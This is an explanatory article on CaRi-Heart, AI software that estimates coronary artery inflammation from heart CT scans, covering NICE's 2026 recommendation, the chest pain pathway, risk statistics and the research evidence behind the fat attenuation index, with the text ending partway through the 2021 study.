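# CaRi-Heart and NICE: the AI test for heart attack risk recommended for the NHS in December 2026

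## Chest pain, heart CT scans and what NICE decides

On 2 December 2026 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), the public body that advises the NHS in England on treatments and tests, recommended CaRi-Heart for people who have a CT scan of the heart after chest pain. CaRi-Heart is AI software from Caristo Diagnostics, a company that grew out of the University of Oxford. It estimates inflammation in the coronary arteries from a scan the patient has already had, and combines that estimate with plaque and ordinary risk factors to calculate the person's risk of dying from heart disease over the next eight years. In March 2023, after a quick review of the early evidence, NICE had recommended the software only for research. The new recommendation covers everyone who has the scan because of chest pain, according to *Groundbreaking AI technology that predicts heart attack risk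 approved for NHS use*, an announcement by the NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre, which backed the research.

### Plaque, rupture and heart attack

The coronary arteries run across the surface of the heart and supply its muscle with blood. In coronary artery disease (CAD), fatty plaque builds up on the inside of their walls. Plaque can gradually narrow an artery until the muscle gets enough blood at rest but too little during exertion or stress. This causes angina, a chest pain that fades with rest. Plaque can also become inflamed and suddenly rupture. A blood clot then forms over the tear and blocks the artery, and the muscle beyond the blockage begins to die. This is a heart attack (myocardial infarction), and it can kill within minutes.

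A plaque too small to cause angina can still rupture, so a person whose arteries show no serious narrowing may be at risk of a heart attack.

*CaRi-Heart for predicting cardiac risk in adults with suspected coronary artery disease* (2026), NICE's scope for the latest assessment, cites British Heart Foundation estimates of 2.3 million people living with coronary artery disease in the UK, about 1.5 million of them men, and around 63,000 deaths a year. High cholesterol, high blood pressure, diabetes, smoking, heavy drinking and a family history raise the risk. The disease is more common in older people, men, people in deprived areas and people of South Asian and African heritage, and doctors may miss it in women.

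### From the GP to the scanner

A 58-year-old man who feels tightness in his chest when he climbs stairs might see his GP, who suspects angina and refers him to a rapid access chest pain clinic at the local hospital. Other patients come through an emergency department or from a cardiologist who already sees them. The clinic takes the man's history and records his heart's electrical activity with an electrocardiogram (ECG). Under NICE's chest pain guideline, the clinic should offer him CT coronary angiography (CTCA) as the first test if his symptoms fit typical or atypical angina. It should also offer the scan if the pain does not resemble angina but the ECG shows certain abnormalities.

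CTCA is a CT scan with an injected dye that makes the inside of the coronary arteries visible. About 300,000 people in England have one each year, according to the NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre. A specialist reads the images and reports where plaque is and how far it narrows each artery. The usual cut-off for a significant narrowing is 70% of the diameter in a major coronary artery, or 50% in the left main artery, the short trunk that feeds most of the left side of the heart. CAD is called obstructive if plaque causes a significant narrowing and non-obstructive if it doesn't.

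If the report shows a significant narrowing, the man is diagnosed with stable angina. He gets a short-acting nitrate to relieve attacks and a beta-blocker or calcium-channel blocker to prevent them. He also gets drugs such as a statin or aspirin to lower his risk of a heart attack. A small proportion of patients later have a stent or bypass surgery.

If the images are inconclusive or show a narrowing of uncertain importance, the clinic orders a functional test, which checks whether the heart muscle runs short of blood under stress. This may be a nuclear scan, an ultrasound or an MRI. NICE also advises hospitals to consider HeartFlow FFRCT, software that uses the CTCA images to estimate how far a narrowing restricts blood flow. The pathway therefore already includes extra software analysis of the same scan, although HeartFlow assesses a present obstruction, while CaRi-Heart assesses future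 risk. Patients whose results remain unclear after these tests may need invasive angiography, in which a cardiologist threads a catheter from the wrist or groin to the heart and injects the dye there.

And if the scan shows no significant narrowing, the clinic usually tells the patient so and discharges him to his GP.

### The patients whom the clinic sends home

In a large UK cohort that NICE cites, around 81% of people who had a CTCA did not have obstructive CAD. If the same share holds across England, about 243,000 of the 300,000 people who have the scan each year do not have it. Some of them have clean arteries, and others have plaque that has not yet narrowed their arteries much. Clinics usually reassure both groups and arrange little follow-up.

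The reassurance is mostly sound about what caused the pain but less reliable about future risk. People are sent for the scan because a doctor already found their symptoms or risk factors worrying, so their risk is higher than the general population's, and some later have heart attacks or die of heart disease. A standard CTCA report does not measure inflammation in the arteries, and Caristo offers software intended to measure it.

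The clinical experts NICE consulted said that an ordinary CTCA already shows calcium, the amount of plaque and features of the plaque that can identify higher-risk patients, but that doctors do not use this information consistently. They also described confusion over how to treat people with little or no narrowing. Some doctors follow the approach for primary prevention, which aims to prevent a first heart attack or stroke, while others follow the more intensive approach for secondary prevention, which aims to prevent another one. NICE compares CaRi-Heart with current practice, including these inconsistencies, so any benefit could come from measuring inflammation or from a report that prompts doctors to treat plaque they could already see.

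GPs use the QRISK3 calculator to decide who needs preventive treatment, but it fits chest pain patients poorly. It estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years from their age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking habits and other details. Its designers meant it for people who mostly have no symptoms, whereas patients come to a chest pain clinic because of symptoms or suspected disease. It also takes no account of the scan, so two men with the same age, blood pressure and medical history get the same score even if one has clean arteries and the other has plaque in all of them. Doctors cannot directly compare a QRISK3 percentage with one from CaRi-Heart, because QRISK3 includes non-fatal events and strokes over ten years, while CaRi-Heart covers only cardiac deaths over eight.

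The usual treatment is a statin, which reduces the amount of cholesterol the liver makes. This slows the build-up of plaque and makes heart attacks and strokes less likely. NICE's guideline on cardiovascular risk recommends that doctors offer a statin to people with a QRISK3 score of 10% or more, and a high-intensity statin to people who already have cardiovascular disease. Patients whose cholesterol stays too high can add other drugs, such as ezetimibe. Doctors use drugs that target inflammation itself much less often. European guidelines list colchicine, one such drug, as an option, but NICE's experts said that UK doctors do not widely use it for this purpose and that the evidence remains limited. A doctor who learns that a patient's arteries are inflamed will therefore usually prescribe a drug that lowers cholesterol.

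### How NICE assesses a test

A risk score improves health only if it picks out the right people, doctors then treat those people differently, and the extra treatment prevents illness. NICE has to judge all three and then decide whether the result is worth the money. It does this for tests, devices and software, including AI, through its HealthTech programme.

In the manual for that programme, NICE (2025) groups its assessments by the stage a product has reached. An early-use assessment, called an "early value assessment" when NICE first reviewed CaRi-Heart, is a quick review of a promising product with limited evidence. The committee can conditionally recommend the product for a fixed period, while hospitals use it and researchers collect the missing data. NICE then assesses it again. The committee can also decline to recommend the product, as it did in that first review of CaRi-Heart, when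 NICE restricted the software to research.

A routine-use assessment is the full review, in which the committee considers whether a product is clinically effective and cost-effective enough for widespread use across the NHS. NICE reviewed the newer evidence on CaRi-Heart in November 2025 and decided to update its guidance. The March 2026 scope put the software forward for routine use.

NICE first decides what question to answer, which patients to consider and what to compare the test with, which typically takes about ten weeks. If the evidence is large or complex, it then commissions an external assessment group (EAG), an independent academic team that reviews the studies and may build an economic model. This stage typically takes 12 to 30 weeks. The company can point out factual errors in the group's report, but the group remains responsible for its content. A committee then meets in public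 to discuss the evidence with clinical and patient experts, who leave before it makes its decision in private. NICE takes comments on the draft guidance for 15 working days, and the committee may meet again if the comments could change its mind.

After NICE approves the final draft, stakeholders have 21 days to object, but only on the grounds that NICE broke its own published process or got a fact wrong. A company cannot object at this stage that the committee misjudged a study, because NICE does not count a difference of scientific judgement as a factual error.

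### Four measures of a risk score

Studies of a test like CaRi-Heart report several statistics, and a score can do well on one and badly on another. The examples here use invented figures.

A **hazard ratio** compares how fast events happen in two groups. If 6 in every 1,000 people with inflamed arteries die of heart disease each year, against 2 in every 1,000 people without inflammation, the hazard ratio is 3. Researchers usually adjust the ratio, meaning they estimate it for people who are alike in age, sex, smoking and so on. The risk can be small even when the hazard ratio is large. In this example, the death rate is three times as high with inflammation, but 994 of every 1,000 people with inflamed arteries don't die of heart disease that year.

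**Discrimination** is how well a score separates people who will have an event from people who will not. Researchers usually measure it by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that the score gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who died during the study than to a randomly chosen person who survived it. A score with an AUC of 0.80 ranks 80% of such pairs correctly. Tossing a coin would rank 50% correctly, which is an AUC of 0.50.

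The AUC depends only on the order, so a score could double everyone's predicted risk and keep the same AUC. Researchers therefore also check **calibration**, which is how well the predicted risks match what then happens. Among 1,000 people with a predicted risk of 5%, about 50 should die within the period. If only 20 do, the predicted risk is two and a half times the actual risk, and doctors who prescribe statins above a certain percentage will treat too many people. This can easily happen when researchers build a score from one group of patients and hospitals then use it on a healthier group.

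**Reclassification** is the movement of patients from one risk category to another when doctors add a new score. If 30 out of 100 people at low risk by the old method are at high risk by the new one, the new score has reclassified 30% of them. This alone is little evidence that the new score is better, because a score assigned at random would also move many people. Researchers need to check whether the people who moved up go on to have more heart attacks than the people who stayed where they were.

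### What the NHS will pay for a year of health

NICE measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) so that it can compare a heart test with a hip operation or a cancer drug. One QALY is one year of life in full health. Years in poorer health count for less, so four years at three-quarters of full health make 3 QALYs.

The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) is then the extra cost of an option divided by the extra QALYs it brings:

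ICER = (cost with the test − cost without it) ÷ (QALYs with the test − QALYs without it)

Suppose that testing 100 people adds £30,000 to NHS spending, counting the test, doctors' time and additional drugs, minus the savings from prevented heart attacks. Suppose also that one of the 100 gains two years in full health as a result. The ICER is £30,000 divided by 2, or £15,000 per QALY. The other 99 people gain nothing, which is quite normal in prevention, but it means the result depends on a rare event. If the one person who benefits gained only one year, the ICER would double to £30,000.

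NICE judges the ICER against a threshold because the NHS budget is limited and money spent on one service is not available for another. It had no explicit threshold when it began work in 1999, but in 2004 it adopted a range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. According to the Department of Health and Social Care, this range reflected the pattern of its committees' earlier decisions. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) explains how the range works for medicines. An ICER below the lower figure normally supports a recommendation. Between the two figures, the committee also considers other factors, such as uncertainty in the estimate. Above the upper figure, the medicine does not count as cost-effective.

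In 2026 the government raised the range for the first time, to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY. So far it has confirmed the increase only for technology appraisals, the NICE programme that deals mainly with medicines. NICE has proposed the higher range for all its guidance, but the government decides, and NICE has said that the increase does not yet apply to other HealthTech guidance. A test such as CaRi-Heart is therefore still judged against the range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY.

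## How inflamed arteries change the fat around them: the research up to 2018

The coronary arteries run through a layer of fat on the surface of the heart. CaRi-Heart uses this fat to estimate inflammation in the artery wall, which doctors have no practical way to measure directly. They cannot routinely take samples from a living patient's coronary arteries, and blood markers such as C-reactive protein rise with inflammation anywhere in the body. The fat appears on every CTCA. Researchers at the University of Oxford found that its composition changes next to an inflamed artery, and that a CT scanner can detect the change.

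### Smaller fat cells and more water

Fat tissue contains immature cells, called preadipocytes, and mature fat cells. As a cell matures, it stores lipid, the body's oily energy reserve, until droplets fill most of the cell. Tissue full of large, mature cells is therefore mostly lipid and contains less water for its volume than tissue with many small, immature cells.

An inflamed artery wall releases cytokines, small proteins that carry signals between cells. Some spread into the fat next to the artery, where they make preadipocytes multiply but keep them from maturing. Inflammation may also cause mature fat cells to break down their stored lipid. As a result, fat close to the artery has smaller cells, less lipid and more water, and the effect fades with distance.

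Earlier research had mostly asked whether the fat around an artery damages it, but signals travel both ways between the two. *Atherosclerosis affecting fat* (Antoniades, Kotanidis and Berman, 2019) compares the fat to a "thermometer" of the artery wall. Charalambos Antoniades, a cardiologist at Oxford, led the research behind CaRi-Heart. Using the fat this way was appealing partly because inflammation in the wall begins before plaque forms, so the fat might reveal a problem while the artery still looks normal.

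A CT scanner divides the body into tiny blocks, called voxels, and measures how strongly each one absorbs X-rays, known as its attenuation. Attenuation is measured in Hounsfield units (HU), with water at 0 and air at −1,000. Fat absorbs less than water and usually lies between −190 and −30 HU. Among the heart surgery patients in the first Oxford study, typical values were about −100 HU for fat under the skin of the chest and about −73 HU for fat around the heart, where the cells are smaller. When fat gains water, its value rises towards 0, so a "high" value in this research is a less negative one, and −70 HU is higher than −80 HU.

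### The 2017 study

Antonopoulos, Sanna and colleagues introduced the fat attenuation index (FAI) in *Detecting human coronary inflammation by imaging perivascular fat* (*Science Translational Medicine*, 2017). They combined cell experiments, tissue samples from surgery and scans of patients.

The cell experiments tested whether an inflamed artery can cause the change. Fresh human coronary arteries are hard to obtain, so the team used small pieces of aorta, the body's main artery, that surgeons had removed during bypass operations. They treated some pieces for a week with angiotensin II, a hormone that inflames the artery wall, then washed it off and put the tissue next to preadipocytes from the fat around the same patient's right coronary artery. These preadipocytes stored less lipid than preadipocytes grown alone, and those next to untreated aorta stored an intermediate amount. Three cytokines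 had a similar effect without any artery tissue. The aorta experiment had only six samples per group, but it is the most direct evidence that the signal runs from artery to fat.

Next, the researchers had to show that CT attenuation reflects the size of fat cells. They collected fat from 453 patients during heart surgery, scanned it, and examined samples for cell size and the activity of genes that mark mature fat cells. Fat with larger, more mature cells had more negative attenuation. In 105 patients who also had a CT scan, attenuation measured inside the body correlated with that of the removed fat.

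In a smaller group of bypass patients, fat attached to the right coronary artery had smaller cells than fat 2 cm away. The fat near the artery did not show more inflammation, which Antonopoulos and colleagues took as a sign that the signals came from the artery. But they had at most a dozen pairs of samples and could have missed a modest difference.

The team then measured the fat on the CTCA scans of 273 people, 156 of whom had significant plaque. The fat's attenuation fell steadily with distance from the artery wall. Close to the wall, it was higher in people with CAD than in people without it, but 2 cm away the two groups did not differ. The index showed no relation to the amount of calcium in the same stretch of artery, so it seemed to provide information that an ordinary scan does not.

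Ten other patients had a CTCA within about three days of a heart attack. The fat around the ruptured plaque averaged 8.8 HU higher than the fat further up the same artery. All ten had just received a stent there, and metal can distort a CT image, but the fat around stents at other plaques and around older stents in stable patients did not show the same rise. Five of the heart attack patients had a second scan five weeks later, and the value had fallen. Calcium does not recede like this, so the index might also be able to track treatment. But a test of future risk needs the fat to change before a rupture, and these scans do not show whether it did because they were all taken afterwards.

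Antoniades expected the index to predict heart attacks but told Medical Xpress (2017) that "we need to wait for the study to be completed". A UK patent application already covered the method.

### How to calculate the index

The FAI is the average attenuation of the fat in a fixed region around an artery. For the right coronary artery, the calculation has four steps:

1. Skip the first 10 mm of the artery, where the wall of the aorta could interfere, and trace the next 40 mm.
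2. Mark out all the tissue between the artery's outer wall and a distance equal to the artery's own diameter.
3. Keep only the voxels between −190 and −30 HU. This removes muscle, calcium and the injected dye.
4. Take the average of the voxels that remain.

For the heart's other two main arteries, the left anterior descending and the left circumflex, researchers use the first 40 mm. The outer limit of one diameter is a convention. Antonopoulos and colleagues noted that there is no clear biological definition of where the fat belonging to an artery ends.

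For an artery 3.5 mm wide, the region is a tube of tissue 3.5 mm thick and 40 mm long, with a volume of about 3 cubic centimetres. It contains many thousands of voxels. If it had only six, measuring −100, −85, −75, −60, −10 and +40 HU, the calculation would drop the last two because they fall outside the range for fat. The FAI would be the average of the other four, −80 HU. If inflammation raised each of those four values by 10 HU, the FAI would be −70 HU.

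In the 2017 study, the index was this plain average. In the next study, the team also weighted the result and adjusted it for technical features of the scan. Most other groups have measured the plain average, so they have not tested exactly the same index.

### CRISP-CT: does the index predict deaths?

*Non-invasive detection of coronary inflammation using computed tomography* (Oikonomou, Marwan and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2018) reported the first large study of outcomes. The study, CRISP-CT, used CTCA scans that hospitals in Erlangen, Germany, and Cleveland, Ohio, had taken for ordinary clinical reasons. Researchers in Oxford measured the fat without knowing what had happened to the patients, then compared the measurements with later deaths. The paper lists Caristo Diagnostics among the authors' affiliations.

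A high FAI around the right coronary or the left anterior descending artery predicted death from heart disease, but one around the left circumflex did not. Values around the first two arteries were closely related, so the researchers used the right coronary artery to represent the whole heart. The average FAI was −75 HU in Erlangen and −77 HU in Cleveland, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much patients varied) of about 8.5 HU. In both cities, patients whose FAI was one standard deviation higher had roughly twice the risk of dying from heart disease.

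The risk rose most steeply at the upper end, so the team looked for a cut-off. In the Erlangen data, −70.1 HU best separated patients who died of heart disease from the others, and the team then tried the same value in Cleveland. The hazard ratios in the table compare people at or above the cut-off with people below it. The researchers adjusted the ratios for age, sex, the usual risk factors, tube voltage, the extent of CAD and high-risk plaque features. The 95% confidence interval is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

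| | Erlangen | Cleveland |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,872 | 2,040 |
| Median age | 62 | 53 |
| Median follow-up | 72 months | 54 months |
| Confirmed cardiac deaths | 26 | 48 |
| Hazard ratio for cardiac death (95% confidence interval) | 9.04 (3.35 to 24.40) | 5.62 (2.90 to 10.88) |
| Share of cardiac deaths at or above the cut-off | 67.7% | 52.9% |
| Share of people at or above the cut-off who died of heart disease | 5.9% | 7.0% |
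| AUC without the FAI | 0.913 | 0.763 |
| AUC with the FAI | 0.962 | 0.838 |

The Cleveland figures are more reliable. The researchers had picked the cut-off because it worked well in Erlangen, which tends to exaggerate the result there, and Erlangen's 26 deaths are very few for a model that adjusts for so many factors. But even the lower end of the Cleveland interval is close to a threefold risk, and adding the FAI also improved the predictions of a model that already included plaque.

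About 93 of every 100 people in Cleveland with a high FAI did not die of heart disease during the study, and nearly half of the cardiac deaths were among people with a low FAI. Adding the index to the researchers' risk model lowered the estimated risk for 80% of the Cleveland patients who did not die of heart disease. Among those who did, it raised the estimate for 56% and lowered it for 44%. Most of the improvement therefore came from lowering the estimates for people who did not die of heart disease.

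Oikonomou and colleagues also suggested that treatment might remove the extra risk. A high FAI did not clearly predict cardiac death among patients whose doctors recommended starting a statin or aspirin after the scan (hazard ratio 2.85, interval 0.44 to 18.49), but it did predict cardiac death among those with no recommended change (18.71, interval 2.01 to 174.04). Both intervals are wide, and they overlap from about 2 to 18, so the data cannot show whether treatment made a difference. The researchers called for randomised trials to find out.

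### What else changes the reading

Ma, Fari and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of pericoronary adipose tissue attenuation on CT*, reviewed the research and found that groups of patients typically differed by only about 3 to 10 HU. They questioned whether a measure with such small differences could be useful for individual patients. The way a hospital makes the scan can shift the value by more than these differences.

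The largest known influence is the voltage of the X-ray tube, which sets the energy of the X-rays. Hospitals increasingly use low voltages to reduce the radiation dose. *Towards reference values of pericoronary adipose tissue attenuation* (Ma, Ties and colleagues, 2020) reported averages of −95.6 HU at 70 kilovolts (kV) and −79.3 HU at 120 kV in people without CAD. This 16 HU gap is almost twice the standard deviation in CRISP-CT. With a fixed cut-off of −70.1 HU, the same patient could be classed as high-risk at one hospital and low-risk at another.

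Researchers disagree on how to correct for voltage. *Longitudinal Effects of Lipid-Lowering Treatment on High-Risk Plaque Features* (2025) divides values from 100 kV scans by 1.114 to make them comparable with values from 120 kV scans. The averages from 2020, −82.7 HU at 100 kV and −79.3 HU at 120 kV, imply a factor of only about 1.04. A reading of −82.7 HU would become −74 HU with the first correction and −79 HU with the second, a difference of 5 HU, which is as large as many of the differences between patient groups.

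The software that turns the scanner's raw signals into images also affects the measured attenuation of the fat. It applies a filter, called a kernel, that makes the picture sharper or smoother, and often a further step that removes noise. In *The pericoronary adipose tissue attenuation in CT strongly depends on kernels*, Lisi, Klambauer and colleagues (2024) used four kernels to reconstruct the scans of 20 people without CAD. The attenuation of the fat in the same scans depended strongly on the kernel.

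The injected dye is another possible source of error, because its brightness can spill over into neighbouring voxels. Antonopoulos and colleagues checked this in 30 people without plaque and found no link between the brightness of the dye and the FAI. But Ma and colleagues' 2023 review cites a later study in which the amount of dye did affect the measurement.

Body size seems to affect attenuation less than tube voltage does. In a 2025 simulation, *Quantification of water and lipid composition of perivascular adipose tissue*, attenuation varied by 3.6% between small and large patients but by 21.9% between 80 and 135 kV. Men tend to have higher attenuation than women.

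The Oxford group responds that such factors have little influence once the measurement follows a standard method. In CRISP-CT, tube voltage, the brightness of the dye and the width of the artery together explained only about 5% of the variation in fat attenuation. But all its scans used either 100 or 120 kV, so the figure does not cover the lower voltages that cause the largest shifts.

A more basic difficulty is that there is no accepted test for coronary inflammation to check the FAI against. The usual scan for inflammation is positron emission tomography (PET) with a radioactive sugar, which collects in active cells. Antonopoulos and colleagues compared it with the FAI in 40 people. In fat under the skin, the two measures agreed well. A cut-off of −113.3 HU picked out 90% of the people with high sugar uptake and produced no false alarms. In the fat around the heart, where the FAI is meant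 to be used, they found no relation, because heart muscle absorbs so much of the sugar that its signal swamps that of the fat beside it.

The claim that the FAI measures coronary inflammation therefore rests on the cell experiments, the tissue samples and the small group of heart attack patients. The index could predict deaths even if the claim were partly wrong. The claim's accuracy matters more for treatment, because a doctor who prescribes an anti-inflammatory drug on the basis of a high FAI is assuming that inflammation caused the high reading.

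### What other groups found

Many hospitals have since measured the fat with ordinary research software and compared the plain average with later events, and several found a link. Researchers who reanalysed SCOT-HEART, a large Scottish trial of CTCA, reported that fat attenuation and a soft, fatty type of plaque both predicted heart attacks, and that each added to the other's predictive value. A 2026 review, *Cardiac CT for personalized phenotyping in stable coronary artery disease*, cites this as part of the evidence confirming the measure's value. In Japan, *High pericoronary adipose tissue attenuation on computed tomography angiography predicts cardiovascular events* (Ichikawa, Miyoshi and colleagues, 2022) studied 333 people with type 2 diabetes and found more events among those with values above −70.7 HU around the left anterior descending artery.

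*Pericoronary adipose tissue for predicting long-term outcomes* (van Rosendael, Kamperidis and colleagues, 2024) describes three other studies in which fat attenuation predicted little or nothing more. In patients with acute chest pain, it added nothing to a standard grading of the CTCA. In patients referred for invasive angiography, it did not predict events, whichever of the three arteries it was measured around. In the third study, it added some information, but the amount of plaque and signs of poor blood supply were stronger predictors.

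Their own study followed 483 patients with CAD in Turku, Finland, for a median of 9.5 years, longer than most earlier research. Of these, 88 died, had a heart attack or developed unstable angina. Neither the average attenuation around all of a patient's plaques, the value at the narrowest point, nor the highest value anywhere predicted these events. People with above-average attenuation did slightly better, with 79.9% having no event, compared with 69.2% of the rest. van Rosendael and colleagues think this reversal was probably due to chance.

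The Turku study differs from CRISP-CT in ways that could hide a real effect. It left out people without plaque and measured the fat beside each plaque instead of along a standard stretch of artery. It counted deaths from any cause because the researchers did not know why people had died. They also could not adjust for scanner settings or heart rate. They suggest that the fat may change only shortly before a heart attack. If so, a single scan would be a poor guide to events many years later, a problem for any test that predicts risk over eight years.

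*Pericoronary adipose tissue attenuation as a marker of global coronary inflammation* (Dvinelis, Sakalauske and colleagues, 2026) followed 772 people with plaque in Lithuania for a median of 70 months. Higher attenuation was associated with more events even after adjustment for risk factors, narrowing and the amount of plaque, but the effect was small, with a hazard ratio of 1.014 for each additional HU. A difference of 8.5 HU would correspond to about a 13% higher risk, whereas in CRISP-CT it was associated with twice the risk of cardiac death. On its own, the measure had an AUC of 0.591, only slightly above the 0.50 expected by chance. The best cut-off was −79.7 HU, almost 10 HU below the one from CRISP-CT.

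Part of the gap may come from the choice of outcomes. Of the 111 people who had an event in the Lithuanian study, 53 had a planned stent or bypass operation and only 7 died of cardiovascular disease. Doctors usually plan these procedures because an artery is narrow, and inflammation may have little to do with it.

The Oxford group's main reply to the weak results is that these studies did not measure the FAI. According to van Rosendael and colleagues, the developers say that their algorithm corrects for technical, anatomical and biological influences that the plain average does not. The voltage data make this plausible, and Caristo later built such corrections into the standardised FAI-Score that CaRi-Heart reports. But the algorithm is proprietary, so other hospitals cannot simply run it on their own scans to see whether it gives a stronger result. Tube voltage alone also cannot explain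 the difference, because Dvinelis and colleagues corrected for it and still found only a weak effect.

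## How CaRi-Heart turns a scan into a risk estimate: the product of 2021

CaRi-Heart corrects the FAI for differences between scanners and patients before using it to estimate risk. In *Standardized measurement of coronary inflammation using cardiovascular computed tomography*, Oikonomou, Antonopoulos and colleagues (2021) described the product and tested it on the CRISP-CT patients.

Caristo Diagnostics, the Oxford spin-out that sells CaRi-Heart, existed by September 2018, when CRISP-CT was published. Its founders are Charalambos Antoniades, Keith Channon and Stefan Neubauer, all of the university's division of cardiovascular medicine, and Cheerag Shirodaria. The company has an exclusive licence to the patents on the method. The 2021 paper is the developers' evaluation of their own product. Its authors include all four founders and four other Caristo employees, one of whom worked on the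 statistics, and Caristo supplied the CaRi-Heart analyses.

### From the hospital archive to the FAI

Hospitals keep their scans in a digital archive. To order a report, a hospital sends the CTCA images and the patient's clinical details over a secure link to Caristo, which analyses them on cloud servers.

The software first identifies which voxels show the arteries and which show the fat around them, a task called segmentation. It uses a deep learning network, a machine learning model that learns patterns from example images. This is the clearest use of AI in the product. A trained operator at Caristo then checks the outlines and corrects them where necessary. *Perivascular Fat*, a review of the research, lists poor image quality, unusual anatomy and narrow arteries among the factors that make some scans harder to segment.

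In the 2021 study, three analysts at an Oxford laboratory did the checking, and their results agreed almost perfectly. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was between 0.98 and 0.99 for all three arteries. This comparison covered only different readings of the same scans, so a second scan of the same patient might still give a different result.

Caristo returns the report within 48 hours. NICE lists keeping to this time as a possible obstacle if more hospitals adopt the software. An obvious reason is that Caristo's operators check each scan. If hospitals sent Caristo all of the roughly 300,000 scans done in England each year, the operators would have to check about 820 a day.

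Once the outlines are fixed, the software calculates the FAI for each of the three main arteries, which is simple arithmetic.

### From the FAI to the FAI-Score

Raw FAI values from different hospitals are not directly comparable, so CaRi-Heart converts them into FAI-Scores. It adjusts each artery's value for technical settings such as tube voltage, how fat is distributed around that artery, and the patient's age and sex. The main text of the 2021 paper names these factors but gives no formula, so outside researchers cannot check the adjustment, though they can test whether the score predicts deaths.

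The correction seems to improve the measure. In CRISP-CT, the raw FAI around the left circumflex artery did not predict cardiac death, but the FAI-Score for the same artery did in both Cleveland and Erlangen.

Scores rise with age, so the report also gives each score as a percentile for the patient's age and sex. Oikonomou and colleagues drew the reference curves from the 3,912 people in their study. Doctors had sent all of them for a heart scan, so a patient at the 50th percentile is typical of people sent for one, who may well have more inflammation than healthy people of the same age. Caristo nevertheless told NICE that the score allows a comparison with the general population, according to NICE's *CaRi-Heart for predicting cardiac risk in suspected coronary artery disease* (2023).

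A percentile also only shows how a person ranks against the reference group, so a quarter of that group is above the 75th percentile in any one artery, however much or little inflammation the group has. The report's overall inflammation result is the highest percentile among the arteries measured, so more than a quarter of people will have a result above the 75th. The share would be 58% if the three arteries varied independently, but they tend to vary together, so the true share is probably between 25% and 58%.

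### From the FAI-Score to AI-Risk

The last calculation combines the FAI-Scores with the extent of CAD on the scan, the patient's age and sex, and four clinical risk factors: diabetes, smoking, high blood pressure and high cholesterol. The 2021 model measured the extent of CAD with the modified Duke index, which grades patients by the number, severity and position of their narrowings. The grades range from no narrowing of 50% or more to a narrowing of at least 50% in the left main artery. The study recorded each clinical risk factor as present or absent, whereas QRISK3 uses the patient's actual blood pressure and cholesterol readings.

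Despite its name, AI-Risk appears to have been a conventional statistical model in 2021. The researchers fitted it to the Cleveland data to estimate how much each input raises or lowers the risk of death, and the software applies the same weights to every new patient. The paper's main text does not give the weights. Its diagram of the product includes retraining on new international data, so hospitals may now have a different version from the one in the study.

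The result is the percentage risk of a fatal cardiac event within eight years. This covers deaths from heart attacks, heart failure and dangerous heart rhythms, as well as sudden cardiac death, but not heart attacks that the patient survives.

The UK studies divided the percentages into three classes, which NICE's *Review decision* (2025) sets out:

| AI-Risk | Class | Expected cardiac deaths per 1,000 people over eight years |
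|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Low or medium | Fewer than 50 |
| 5% to under 10% | High | 50 to 99 |
| 10% or more | Very high | 100 or more |

The classes make the result easier to act on, but they exaggerate small differences. Patients at 4.9% and 5.1% have almost the same risk but fall into different classes. "High" is also relative, since at least 90 of every 100 people in that class should go eight years without a fatal cardiac event.

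### One patient's report

Suppose that the 58-year-old man with tightness in his chest also has high blood pressure. His CTCA shows a little plaque but no significant narrowing, and this time the hospital also sends the scan to Caristo. Two days later the doctor receives a report with these results, all of them invented:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Right coronary artery | FAI −69 HU, 92nd percentile |
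| Left anterior descending artery | FAI −73 HU, 81st percentile |
| Left circumflex artery | FAI −72 HU, 60th percentile |
| AI-Risk | 6% |

His overall inflammation result is the 92nd percentile, taken from the right coronary artery because it has the highest percentile of the three arteries. About 92 of every 100 men of his age in the reference group had a lower score for that artery. His AI-Risk of 6% puts him in the high-risk class. The model predicts that 6 of every 100 people with this result will die of heart disease within eight years.

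Oikonomou and colleagues proposed a flowchart for acting on both numbers. It recommends lifestyle changes for people with an AI-Risk under 5%, starting or intensifying a drug such as a statin from 5% to under 10%, and considering an additional drug such as colchicine from 10%. A parallel scale for the inflammation percentiles has thresholds at the 75th and 90th percentiles for the right coronary and left anterior descending arteries, and a single threshold at the 95th for the left circumflex. Under this scheme, the man's AI-Risk is a reason to prescribe a statin, and his 92nd percentile is a reason to consider colchicine too.

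The two scales can differ by much more than this. A 38-year-old woman with no other risk factors could also be at the 92nd percentile and have an AI-Risk below 1%. The researchers would still consider treating her, because they compare such patients to young people with inherited high cholesterol, whom doctors treat even though their short-term risk is low. There is good evidence that lowering cholesterol prevents heart attacks, but the 2021 study did not test whether treating people because of a high FAI-Score does the same.

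The man might have been offered a statin even without CaRi-Heart. If his GP calculated a QRISK3 score of 10% or more, which is common among men of his age with high blood pressure, NICE's guideline would already recommend a statin. How much more the report would help him would depend on whether anyone had calculated his score and whether he had accepted the drug.

The instructions for use state that the CaRi-Heart report does not replace the standard CTCA report and that doctors should not use it as the primary means of diagnosis. Caristo provides guidance on interpreting the results, but NICE noted in March 2026 that there were no established guidelines for treating patients based on them.

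### The 2021 study

The researchers built the risk model with the 2,040 Cleveland patients and tested it on the 1,872 from Erlangen. NICE later described all 3,912 people as a German dataset, but more than half had their scans in Cleveland. The hazard ratios in the table are not adjusted for other risk factors.

| | Cleveland (development) | Erlangen (validation) |
|---|---|---|
| Share with obstructive CAD | 14% | 25% |
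| Share taking a statin at the start | 40% | 35% |
| Hazard ratio per point of FAI-Score, right coronary artery | 1.17 | 1.06 |
| Hazard ratio per point of FAI-Score, left anterior descending artery | 1.11 | 1.07 |
| Hazard ratio per point of FAI-Score, left circumflex artery | 1.19 | 1.08 |
| Gain in AUC over the clinical model | 0.085 | 0.149 |

The FAI-Score predicted cardiac death in both cities, but much more weakly in Erlangen. In Cleveland, a score 10 points higher around the right coronary artery corresponds to almost five times the death rate (1.17 times per point, compounded over 10 points), compared with 1.8 times in Erlangen.

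The full risk model had an AUC of 0.833 in Cleveland. A model usually performs better on the patients it was built from than on new ones, and a statistical correction for this lowered the AUC to 0.809.

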